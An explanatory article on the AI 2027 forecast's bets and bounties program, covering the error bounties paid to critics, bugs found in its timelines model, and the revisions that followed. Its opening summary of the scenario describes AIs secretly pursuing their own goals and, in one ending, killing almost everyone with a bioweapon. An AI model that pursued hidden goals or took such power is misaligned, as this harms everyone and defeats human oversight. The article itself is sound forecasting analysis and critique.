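# The AI 2027 bets and bounties program: errors paid for, bets taken and changes made

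## What did the AI 2027 authors offer to people who disagreed?

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of how superhuman artificial intelligence might arrive within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it with a set of supporting forecasts on 3 April 2025, as the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit. They also announced a "bets and bounties program", which offered money to people who found errors, changed their minds or wrote rival scenarios, and invited anyone to bet with them. Their stated goal in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was predictive accuracy. They hoped that if they made concrete predictions and other people disagreed publicly, readers could judge years later who had been right.

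Kokotajlo, who runs the project, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the following five years that many readers came to consider unusually accurate. Lifland, a forecaster who specializes in AI capabilities, did much of the work on the numerical forecasts. Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite the team's drafts in a livelier style.

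In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, especially at programming. In March 2027 the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. AI then takes over more and more of AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. Within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. During this time China steals a copy of the American system, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AIs are working toward goals of their own. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they don't, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design and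 humans keep control, though Lifland conceded in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that this outcome needs a lot of luck.

### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later?

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, rather than their median, the date by which they gave a 50% chance. The two differ when a forecaster thinks that something could happen very soon but could also take decades, because the long tail of late dates pushes the median later without making any one late year especially likely.

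When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that outdoes top human experts across cognitive work, was 2028. Lifland's median was 2031 for AGI and 2030 for the superhuman coder, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

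The choice of year drew criticism almost at once. *Comments on AI 2027* called the title odd, given that the published medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Lifland replied that every author had a modal year of roughly 2027 and gave at least a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then, with Kokotajlo close to 50%. He said the team had picked 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started. When Kokotajlo moved to 2028, they left the story alone, partly because they had already spent over a year on it and partly because 2027 still seemed about as defensible. Lifland granted that they might lose credibility if the year passed without superhuman coders. In November 2025 the authors added a note about modes and medians to the front page.

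An author whose median forecast for a superhuman coder is 2030 has no reason to bet at even odds that one will exist by the end of 2027, even if that author helped write a story in which one exists by then.

### The four offers

AI Futures Project's *About Us* page set out the terms:

- $100 to anyone who found an error in the authors' work.
- At least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, provided the change would have led them to write a substantially different scenario.
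- A bet, with no stake fixed in advance, for anyone who disagreed with a forecast.
- $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative scenario.

The authors named *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as examples of earlier work that would have met the bar for the $2,500. They hoped the money would encourage people to "debate and counter" their scenario and start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and how to steer it toward good outcomes.

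The error bounty was worded as a flat $100, so a wrong date in a footnote would have earned as much as a broken equation in a forecast. The authors did not hold strictly to this and later awarded $500 for a critique that identified several mistakes. The payment for changing their minds was much harder to earn, because a critic had to persuade them on a point large enough to alter the story. The change might have to be larger than Kokotajlo's own one-year shift before publication, which had not led them to rewrite the story, though that was partly because of the work involved.

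The authors linked to a page with more information about the offers, but a search found no copy of it. It is therefore unclear who decided whether a report counted as an error, whether questionable assumptions qualified as well as plain mistakes, and what happened when two people reported the same thing. The offers' wording suggests the authors were the judges, since only they could say whether their minds had changed.

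The procedure for bets is better documented. A few weeks after publication, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* asked people to propose a bet by submitting a form or tagging one of the authors on Twitter. Many had already done so, and the authors were still working through the proposals. They worried that most came down to whether AI would set off an explosion in its own capabilities in 2027 or 2028. They did not want to make the same bet repeatedly, so they asked for bets that depended less on that question, especially conditional ones of the form "if there is an intelligence explosion in those years, X will happen".

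### What the timelines model measures

The error reports with the fullest public record are about the timelines model, the simulation published with AI 2027 that estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. The authors have since replaced it with a newer model, which they were still revising in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines "superhuman coder" by the number and speed of AI agents a company can run. To meet the definition, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at the AI evaluation organization METR, co-wrote this forecast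 but not the scenario. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied separate estimates.

The model relies heavily on METR's measurements of time horizons. METR's researchers give AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people rather than the AI. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project's plain-language guide to the method, gives about one minute for GPT-4 and fifteen minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

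METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onward the doubling time looked more like three and a half months, but on few data points. Going from fifteen minutes to one month of human work (about 167 hours) takes a little over nine doublings, which would last until the second half of 2030 at seven months each, or until around the end of 2027 at three and a half. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9.

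### Method one: extending the trend

The simpler of the model's two methods, time-horizon extension, projects METR's trend forward to the level a superhuman coder would need. Nobody knows what that level is. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of human work. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. His higher figures were so long because he doubted that METR's tidy tasks resemble real work, and thought an AI might need a very long time horizon on them to handle real projects lasting a few months.

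The forecasters also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant, a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance to growth that slows down. The argument for superexponential growth is that long tasks share many of the same skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-month task may have little left to learn before it can do a two-month task. Lifland recalled on AXRP that he had found superexponential growth more plausible, but gave it about the same weight as exponential growth because he saw little empirical support for it and knew that others disagreed.

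The effect on the forecast is large. Ten working years, at 2,000 hours each, is 80,000 times fifteen minutes, or a little over sixteen doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling that takes about 73 months from March 2025, which leads to the spring of 2031. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total after n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

and the same sixteen-odd doublings take about 37 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. The sum also has a ceiling. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so on these central figures AI passes every finite time horizon by December 2028. The choice between Jurkovic's month and a half and Lifland's ten years, a factor of eighty, then shifts the date by less than eight months. With a constant doubling time it would shift it by more than two years.

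The full calculation adds time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts a little because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release, and accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

### Method two: benchmarks and gaps

The authors gave more weight to their other method, benchmarks and gaps. AI Futures Project said the trend extension was a late addition, meant to be easier for readers to understand.

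Benchmarks and gaps starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks with numerical scores. Human experts reached a median score of 0.66 in eight hours, and the best AI result at the time was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores, and the curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Lifland's own range for reaching that score was September 2025 to January 2031.

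An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still not a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, described such a system as one that can handle realistic tasks of about 500 lines of code in a controlled setting. The forecasters listed what would still be missing and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Their median estimates were:

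| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The model then shortens the estimated time, because AI should speed up research as it improves. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. In the simulation, the pace rises toward the estimated level as the gaps close.

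### Ranges, judgment and simulation

Each estimate in the table is the middle of a range, and some of the ranges are very wide. Lifland's estimate of six months for working without ready-made feedback has an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. He guessed three ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to combine them, and accepted the answer because it "seems roughly right". Jurkovic called his figure for the same gap mostly an intuitive guess. Other inputs, such as METR's doubling times, rest on data, but the forecasters still had to decide how much weight to give the recent trend relative to the older one.

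A computer program turns these ranges into a forecast. It picks a random value from each range, calculates when a superhuman coder would arrive if those values were right, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of dates is the forecast, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have produced a superhuman coder. Repeating the calculation shows how the forecasters' uncertainty about the inputs affects the arrival date, but it cannot correct a range set too high or too low, or a formula that behaves in a way its author did not intend.

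In the April 2025 version, the trend extension method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The benchmarks and gaps method gave December 2028 for Lifland, October 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then adjusted for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy, which moved Lifland to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033. Lifland later explained that he had chosen a later date than his model gave partly because the model might rest on a confusion or leave something out. He also said on AXRP that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that they had not derived the story from it. A critic could therefore find a mistake in the model and collect $100 for it without changing the date in the scenario.

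## Which errors were reported and paid for?

Two payments of $500 each are on record. One went to titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who published a long critique of the timelines model on 19 June 2025. The other went to Peter Johnson, who had criticized the same model that spring, on Reddit as Mambo-12345 and on the forum LessWrong under his own name. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* confirmed both payments in December 2025 and accepted that the model had "important limitations and a few outright errors".

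Neither sum follows from the posted rates, which were $100 per error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds. Lifland explained titotal's $500 award in a June 2025 comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He listed three mistakes: a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical output, one argument for superexponential growth was wrong, and the forecasts for RE-Bench were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend. At $100 each, these would have earned $300. He also wrote that the critique did not significantly move their median, so the award was not for changing their minds either. Lifland called the $500 a sign of appreciation. No itemized explanation of Johnson's payment was found.

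The June list left out a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. The authors later called fixing this bug their primary correction. Titotal had found its symptoms, but Lifland wrote in a June comment that he and Kokotajlo had not had time to examine that part of the critique and probably wouldn't, because it mostly concerned a version of the model that he had since updated. He later added a note that changes prompted by titotal might move the median significantly after all. A search found no further payment.

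### A starting point that barely mattered

Johnson complained that the forecast hardly changed when he changed the assumption about how capable today's AI is. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, in summary, that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years.

The cause is the 45-month limit on superexponential growth, which depends on the length of the first doubling and the 10% by which each later one shrinks, but not on the starting time horizon. If AI in early 2025 could handle tasks of only fifteen nanoseconds, rather than fifteen minutes, it would need about 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's threshold of ten working years. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would add more than 13 years. With shrinking doublings, they would add about eight months, raising the total from 36.9 months to 44.8.

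Only 45% of Lifland's simulated runs grew this way, so the overall forecast was less rigid. When Johnson entered a time horizon of fifteen nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, though the most likely date stayed within a few years of the present. Lifland at first cited the later median as evidence that the starting point did matter. Another commenter objected that the model still gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year, which made no sense for such a weak AI. Lifland conceded that this was probably wrong. He had in effect tied the growth settings to AI's current time horizon, so they stopped making sense when someone changed it.

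The test's fifteen-nanosecond time horizon is unrealistic, but the result also matters for the real forecast. If 45% of runs finish early because of the ceiling, only another 5% must finish to reach the median, and those come from roughly the fastest ninth of the runs with a constant doubling time. Johnson argued that the superexponential assumption therefore nearly determined the headline date by itself, yet readers had to find it in a table. Lifland agreed that it should have been more prominent. The 10% figure was also a single guess, used in every superexponential run of the April model. The ceiling would have been 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%.

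Johnson also argued that AI 2027 counted the same evidence twice. It cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as support for superexponential growth, but separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which might explain the acceleration without any superexponential trend. Lifland answered that these were two distinct mechanisms and that a forecast should include both. They are distinct, but a single acceleration cannot count in full as evidence for each. After the two talked directly, they still disagreed on some points, but Lifland had several changes to make to the write-up and the model.

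Kokotajlo and colleagues publicly admitted that they had implemented the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" that did not work for arbitrary starting points. They said that it could not apply to the sloth, because there would be no reason to expect superexponential growth at that level of ability. By December they had explained more exactly that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get 10% shorter as AI improves, they must be longer for weaker AI. On the central figures, an AI with a fifteen-nanosecond time horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach fifteen minutes.

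That takes care of the sloth example. The real forecast still depends just as much on two numbers, the 4.5 months and the 10%, and there was very little data behind the 10%.

### Research that ran slower than without AI

The bug concerned the progress multiplier, which stands at 1 when researchers have no help from AI. In Lifland's central figures it is about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The model has to fill in the values between. If f is the share of the way from the AI of early 2025 to a superhuman coder, the code used

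1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^f.

Lifland had meant to apply the same kind of growth only to the part above 1, which is the part that AI contributes:

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^f.

The two formulas agree at the start and at the end, and nowhere else:

| Share of the way (f) | Multiplier in the code | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (before 2025) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
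| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code calculated √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06, instead of the 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87, that Lifland intended. As a result, research in the simulation sped up too early, and the median arrival date for the superhuman coder was nine months too early.

Titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, a test called a backcast. Going back in time makes f negative. In the code's formula, each step back divides the whole multiplier by the same factor, so it can fall below 1. If a superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away, which was roughly Lifland's median, the multiplier drops below 1 less than three months before the starting date. Taken literally, this would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down in 2024. In the intended formula, only AI's contribution shrinks, so the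 multiplier approaches 1 but never falls below it.

With Jurkovic's settings, titotal's backcast put the overall pace of AI progress in 2022 at about 0.6. The model averages algorithmic progress with growth in computing power, which it holds at 1, so the algorithmic part must have been near 0.2. But Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

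Titotal blamed the equation, which the write-up barely justified. The authors later concluded that the equation in the code was not the one Lifland had wanted. The code offers some support for this, because it stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted, an odd choice if the plan was to interpolate between the full values. The write-up was too vague to show which equation he had intended, and Lifland took responsibility for the bug. A commenter under titotal's critique had proposed much the same fix, which was to treat human research as constant and let only AI's share grow exponentially.

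The authors then tested the corrected formula against six people's estimates of how much earlier models had sped up research, and it matched them fairly well. But the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers working with the project, so the test mainly shows that the code's output now matches its makers' beliefs. METR's measurements are a more independent check. After the fix, the superexponential version of the model reproduced past time horizons much better, and the exponential version did worse. AI Futures Project attributed the improvement to luck, because the authors had not run a backcast before publishing, and they would probably have found the bug themselves if they had.

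### The graph that no model produced

The AI 2027 website had a graph that showed a steeply rising curve of time horizons alongside dots for real AI models. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions with newer models added. Alexander described the curve as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that the new results seemed consistent with it, but that it was much too early to tell.

Titotal asked the authors where the curve had come from and learned that they had drawn it separately instead of generating it with the timelines model. They assumed that each doubling gets 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The higher percentage roughly made up for leaving AI's effect on research out of the curve. The original graph also had smaller faults. It placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at thirty minutes instead of fifteen, and it omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose time horizons the authors considered too short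 to be meaningful.

In response, Lifland plotted the simulated runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them. Kokotajlo said extracting a real run would have taken more time, and the simple rule had seemed close enough given how uncertain everything was. He accepted that a clearer label would have been a good idea. One commenter went further than titotal and called the graph deceptive. The caption included the 15% rule and did not describe the curve as the model's output, but a reader who saw the graph next to a long technical forecast could easily have assumed it was.

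Months later the authors found that the curve did not follow the 15% rule either. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the time horizon itself. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number. Starting from 4, three ordinary doublings give 32, while three doublings of the logarithm give 65,536. The published curve therefore rose faster through 2025 than almost any of the model's own runs, though it reached a similar level at the start of 2027. A curve that followed the 15% rule would have been well within the model's range.

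The authors apologized for the bug but argued that it had worked against them. The published curve lay above the model's central run during 2025, so AI systems that kept up with the curve were ahead of the central run, which was stronger evidence for short timelines than the graph suggested. They were right about the direction of the error, but for months people judged the forecast against a line that was neither the model's nor the one the authors had meant to draw.

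### RE-Bench and the gap before release

Titotal found that the benchmarks and gaps simulation used each forecaster's own guess of when RE-Bench would saturate, rather than the curve fitted to past scores. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026. The authors replied that the curve had informed the guesses, and they reworded the write-up to make this clear. Titotal also wrongly accused them of leaving the guesses out of the write-up, but retracted this when they pointed to the passage.

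A deeper problem was how the method joined RE-Bench to the time-horizon trend. When RE-Bench saturated, the simulation restarted the trend with new guesses of about 2.5 hours for the time horizon and about three months for the doubling time. The time horizon had to double 3.3 times to get from fifteen minutes to 2.5 hours. Lifland's median allowed 1.8 years for this, or one doubling every six and a half months, and then the pace suddenly more than doubled. The simulation also used the three-month figure in runs with exponential growth, where the doubling time was supposed to stay at 4.5 months. Titotal remarked that AI progress seemed to freeze for two years and then start again.

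Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this analysis. They said that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model and was partly a leftover from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons. Later they partly defended the model, saying that the 2.5 hours referred to top experts' working time and that METR's testers might need about five times as long. On METR's scale, Lifland's figures would then imply a doubling every 3.8 months before saturation, which removes most of the jump. This does not fix the problem with the exponential runs, and they accepted that they had not handled those well.

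The authors also gave up an argument about release delays. Their write-up had observed that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 for seven months, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. The write-up counted this as evidence for superexponential growth, but Titotal showed that it tends to be evidence against it. Suppose a company releases two models 24 months apart, having finished the first seven months before its release and the second only one month before. It finished them 30 months apart. If time horizons doubled four times in between, the true doubling time is 7.5 months, not the six that the release dates suggest. Shorter delays can thus make recent progress look faster than it was. Titotal added that the effect on the shape of the curve depends on when the delays shrank, and that GPT-4 probably improved while OpenAI was holding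 it back.

The authors removed the argument. In December AI Futures Project called it a flawed argument from a footnote and said the rest of the case for superexponential growth had been "underdeveloped", though the authors still believed the conclusion.

The AI 2027 team rejected other criticisms outright. Titotal objected that they had guessed the highest score AI could reach on RE-Bench, about 2.0. When titotal estimated this ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had already almost reached it. The team replied that this could not be right, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0, and that an informed guess was better than a fit they knew to be false. Elsewhere, too, they would correct code that did not do what they intended, but they did not count a judgment as an error merely because it lacked data.

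### Errors with no recorded payment

A search found no public list of payments and no record of anyone being paid $100 for an error. The authors may have made small payments privately.

Some of the mistakes described above, such as the misplaced dot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seem to be the kind a $100 bounty was designed for. Another example is a graph of 50% time horizons that Alexander posted with an 80% label and corrected after titotal told him. Titotal's $500 may have covered these two mistakes, although Lifland's list in June mentioned neither.

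Oscar Davies publicly reported another error in *ai 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*. He objected to a sentence in the scenario that says self-improvement for general intelligence had already had minor successes. The sentence links to a paper on iterated amplification, a method for training AI on hard problems by splitting them into easier ones. The paper's experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the researchers explicitly left complex real-world tasks to future work. Davies is right that this is weak support for a claim about general intelligence. However, the scenario claims only minor successes, and a commenter suggested that the authors only meant that a better version of the method would exist by 2027. The discussion under the post contains no reply from the authors and no mention of a bounty.

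## What did the authors change in response?

The corrections pushed back the timelines model's median date for a superhuman coder by more than two years, from August 2027 to November 2029, in the time-horizon method with Lifland's settings. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures, which AI Futures Project gave in December 2025, include everything the authors fixed after hearing from titotal and Johnson, plus a few small improvements they thought of themselves in the month after publication.

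Only nine of the 27 months have a known cause, the bug in the progress multiplier. The authors gave no separate figure for the effect of Johnson's points, and it can't be found by subtraction because the other 18 months include the effect of the authors' own changes.

AI Futures Project called the shift substantial but normal for a young field. Kokotajlo compared it to a change in a well-known model by the researcher Tom Davidson, where correcting some key estimates moved the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. But the original forecast put a superhuman coder only 28 months after publication, and the corrections nearly doubled that to 55 months.

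Lifland's forecast needed less correction than his model did. In August 2026 he wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was glad he had set his overall median at 2030, later than the model's.

### From a quiet update to a new model

The authors began correcting the model before titotal's critique appeared. They had put an updated version, dated 7 May 2025, on the website by 8 June but did not announce it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, wrote that Lifland had released it in response to a draft of titotal's critique. Johnson's objections from the same spring may also have contributed to the update.

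The update treated the 10% shrinkage in doubling times as uncertain instead of fixed, and let superexponential growth begin partway through a simulated run. Its medians were generally a year or two later than the originals, so the update probably accounts for most of the shift that the multiplier correction does not explain.

In June, Lifland linked to this version in his comment under titotal's critique and promised to fix the graph and the description of how RE-Bench entered the model. The authors published their full response in December, nearly six months after the critique, and apologized for the delay. The response is on a secondary blog and is not in the list of posts on AI Futures Project's main blog.

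On 31 December the authors released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which covers both the arrival of automated coding and what follows. Several of its features address criticisms of the old model. The simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. The model no longer uses RE-Bench. The authors chose its settings using backcasts of AI's effect on research speed, the test titotal had run on the old model. They also built a web app for outsiders to explore individual runs.

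The new model also replaced the superhuman coder milestone with the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers. Lifland considers this milestone somewhat easier to reach. Even so, the new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mostly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

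### Edits to the website

Titotal had also accused the authors of presenting guesswork as rigorous research and of misdescribing their own code. They denied both charges but conceded that several passages were unclear. By December they had made these edits, marking the significant ones in the timelines write-up:

- a disclaimer on the timelines forecast, which tells readers that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain
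- the front-page note about modes and medians, dated 22 November 2025, which also tells readers that the authors do not know exactly when AGI will arrive
- a new version of the time-horizon graph that adds real model runs to the original curves, with a notice of the change in both the figure and the text
- a clearer account of where the RE-Bench dates came from
- a warning that "exponential" growth in the model is exponential only before AI starts to speed up research
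- an explanation that the two methods measure time horizons against different people

The note was still on the front page in September 2026, with a link to newer forecasts. The authors did not rewrite the scenario, and they kept its central claim that superhuman AI in 2027 was plausible, although they gave it a lower probability than in April. A 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is compatible with that claim. They added that the claim had never depended on the model alone, since many researchers at AI companies expected AGI about as soon.

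Titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good match to past data. Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Anyone who enrolls is in effect betting that AGI will not come soon, even if they never put a number on it. Titotal had recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed in general but found the advice hard to apply without numbers, because "extreme uncertainty" could mean equal odds of AGI arriving in each of the next thousand years, or some probability on the short timelines common at AI companies.

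He is right that such decisions can't wait for a model that would satisfy a physicist, but that doesn't make a detailed simulation better than a rough guess. In this case, Lifland had used his judgment to add years to the output of the time-horizon method, and his estimate of 2030 was much closer to the corrected result than the original output was.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

The most important change the authors refused to make was to reduce the model's weight on superexponential growth. Titotal thought the weight should be much lower, but AI Futures Project replied in December that the original 45% had been too low.

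One of their two arguments, which METR's researchers had also made, assumes that AI will eventually surpass people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Strictly, the authors apply this argument to "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, but the logic is the same.

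The argument depends on measuring tasks by how long people need for them. Some tasks may always be too hard for any AI, but an infinite time horizon in this sense requires only that AI can do what people can do. Even then, AI's success rate might fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would leave the time horizon finite. Lifland thought this unlikely, and tested the idea by imagining human coders who work a hundred times faster. If a normal attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, a hundred independent attempts give a chance of at least one success of

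1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

This passes 80% once p is above about 1.6%, provided the coders can tell which attempt worked. At a million times normal speed, p only has to be about 1.6 in a million. The calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but a coder who lacks a crucial idea may fail a hundred times for the same reason.

Titotal objected that an AI able to complete extremely long programming tasks would already be a superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the argument was about superintelligence. His reply defends the claim that growth must eventually speed up, but it doesn't establish when. Time horizons could grow exponentially until well after a superhuman coder arrives and speed up only as AI approaches superintelligence, which would leave the forecast for the coder unchanged. Lifland accepted that this was conceivable but expected the speedup to show earlier. When his May update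 raised the chance of superexponential growth at some point to 90%, titotal challenged the increase. Lifland answered that much of the increase applied only at very long time horizons and so had little effect on the forecast.

The other argument, that long tasks share skills such as planning, bears more directly on the timing. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires specialized knowledge, which AI must acquire piece by piece, so progress should come more suddenly once the shared skills matter more. Mowshowitz found this convincing, and argued that anyone who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year effort hard. Titotal doubted it for both people and AIs, partly because short tutorials are plentiful and long ones are rare.

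Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings to see what growth rate this argument implied, without looking at what his estimates would imply as he made them. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30%. He did not consider this strong evidence, because it came from his own experience of coding projects, but there was little other evidence to use.

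The authors kept the old formula but lowered its median from 10% to 8%, because a rate of 30% fitted the past badly. They had also lengthened their estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to at least 5.5. In the old model, these two changes would have raised the 45-month ceiling on superexponential growth to about 69 months. So they became more confident that growth was superexponential but expected it to be less steep.

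Titotal's objection to the choice of curve was harder to answer. METR's data then had only eleven points, and titotal drew several curves that fitted them but led to very different futures. AI Futures Project liked this point and agreed that the recent acceleration was weak evidence for any particular curve. The acceleration could be a temporary burst, or a move to a faster but still exponential trend. Lifland conceded in June that his formula was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible.

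The forecast depends heavily, but not entirely, on the disputed assumption of superexponential growth. Lifland estimated that someone who rejected that assumption but accepted the rest of his updated model should still give more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The model would still include the other source of acceleration, AI's help with research.

### Would a journal have done better?

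The economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued for years that warnings about AI catastrophe need "traditional peer review and formal modeling", cited titotal's critique on his blog as evidence. Mowshowitz, who considered traditional peer review "completely broken", called this absurd. He thought the critique was itself peer review and had worked, because the authors had published their reasoning and code, a qualified stranger had criticized them in detail, and the authors had fixed what was wrong.

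Mowshowitz wanted more uncertainty in nearly all the model's inputs, and he was suspicious of one pair of estimates that titotal had given less attention. In the time-horizon method, Lifland and Jurkovic differed by a factor of about 100 on the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, yet both gave exactly half a month for the lower threshold in the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

The multiplier bug mostly supports Mowshowitz. Titotal found its symptoms by running public code backwards, and journal referees often don't run an author's code. Cowen has a better case on the problems that were visible in the text. A referee could have asked for a backcast, or insisted on more prominence for the superexponential assumption, before the forecast reached a large audience. Public criticism also depends on attention. Titotal was content to ignore AI 2027 until it kept spreading, helped by a YouTube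 video with millions of views, so an equally flawed forecast with few readers might never have had such a careful critic.

### How the forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Changes to the model are only part of the reason the authors' personal forecasts moved. AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, with reasons for most of the changes:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
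|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Forecasts at publication |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |

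The critics' clearest effect was on Lifland's two-year shift in July, but that shift had another cause as well. This was "downlift", which probably refers to METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. His move to 2035 was also partly due to the critics, because their objections had influenced the new model. Kokotajlo did not cite the corrections for any of his changes.

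In January 2026, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, overstated how much the forecast had changed. They compared the authors' old modal year, 2027, with the new model's median, and some presented the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's settings. In response, the authors made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reversed direction and moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The medians moved because METR had revised its measurements, recent models had continued the fast trend, and the two forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the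 time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

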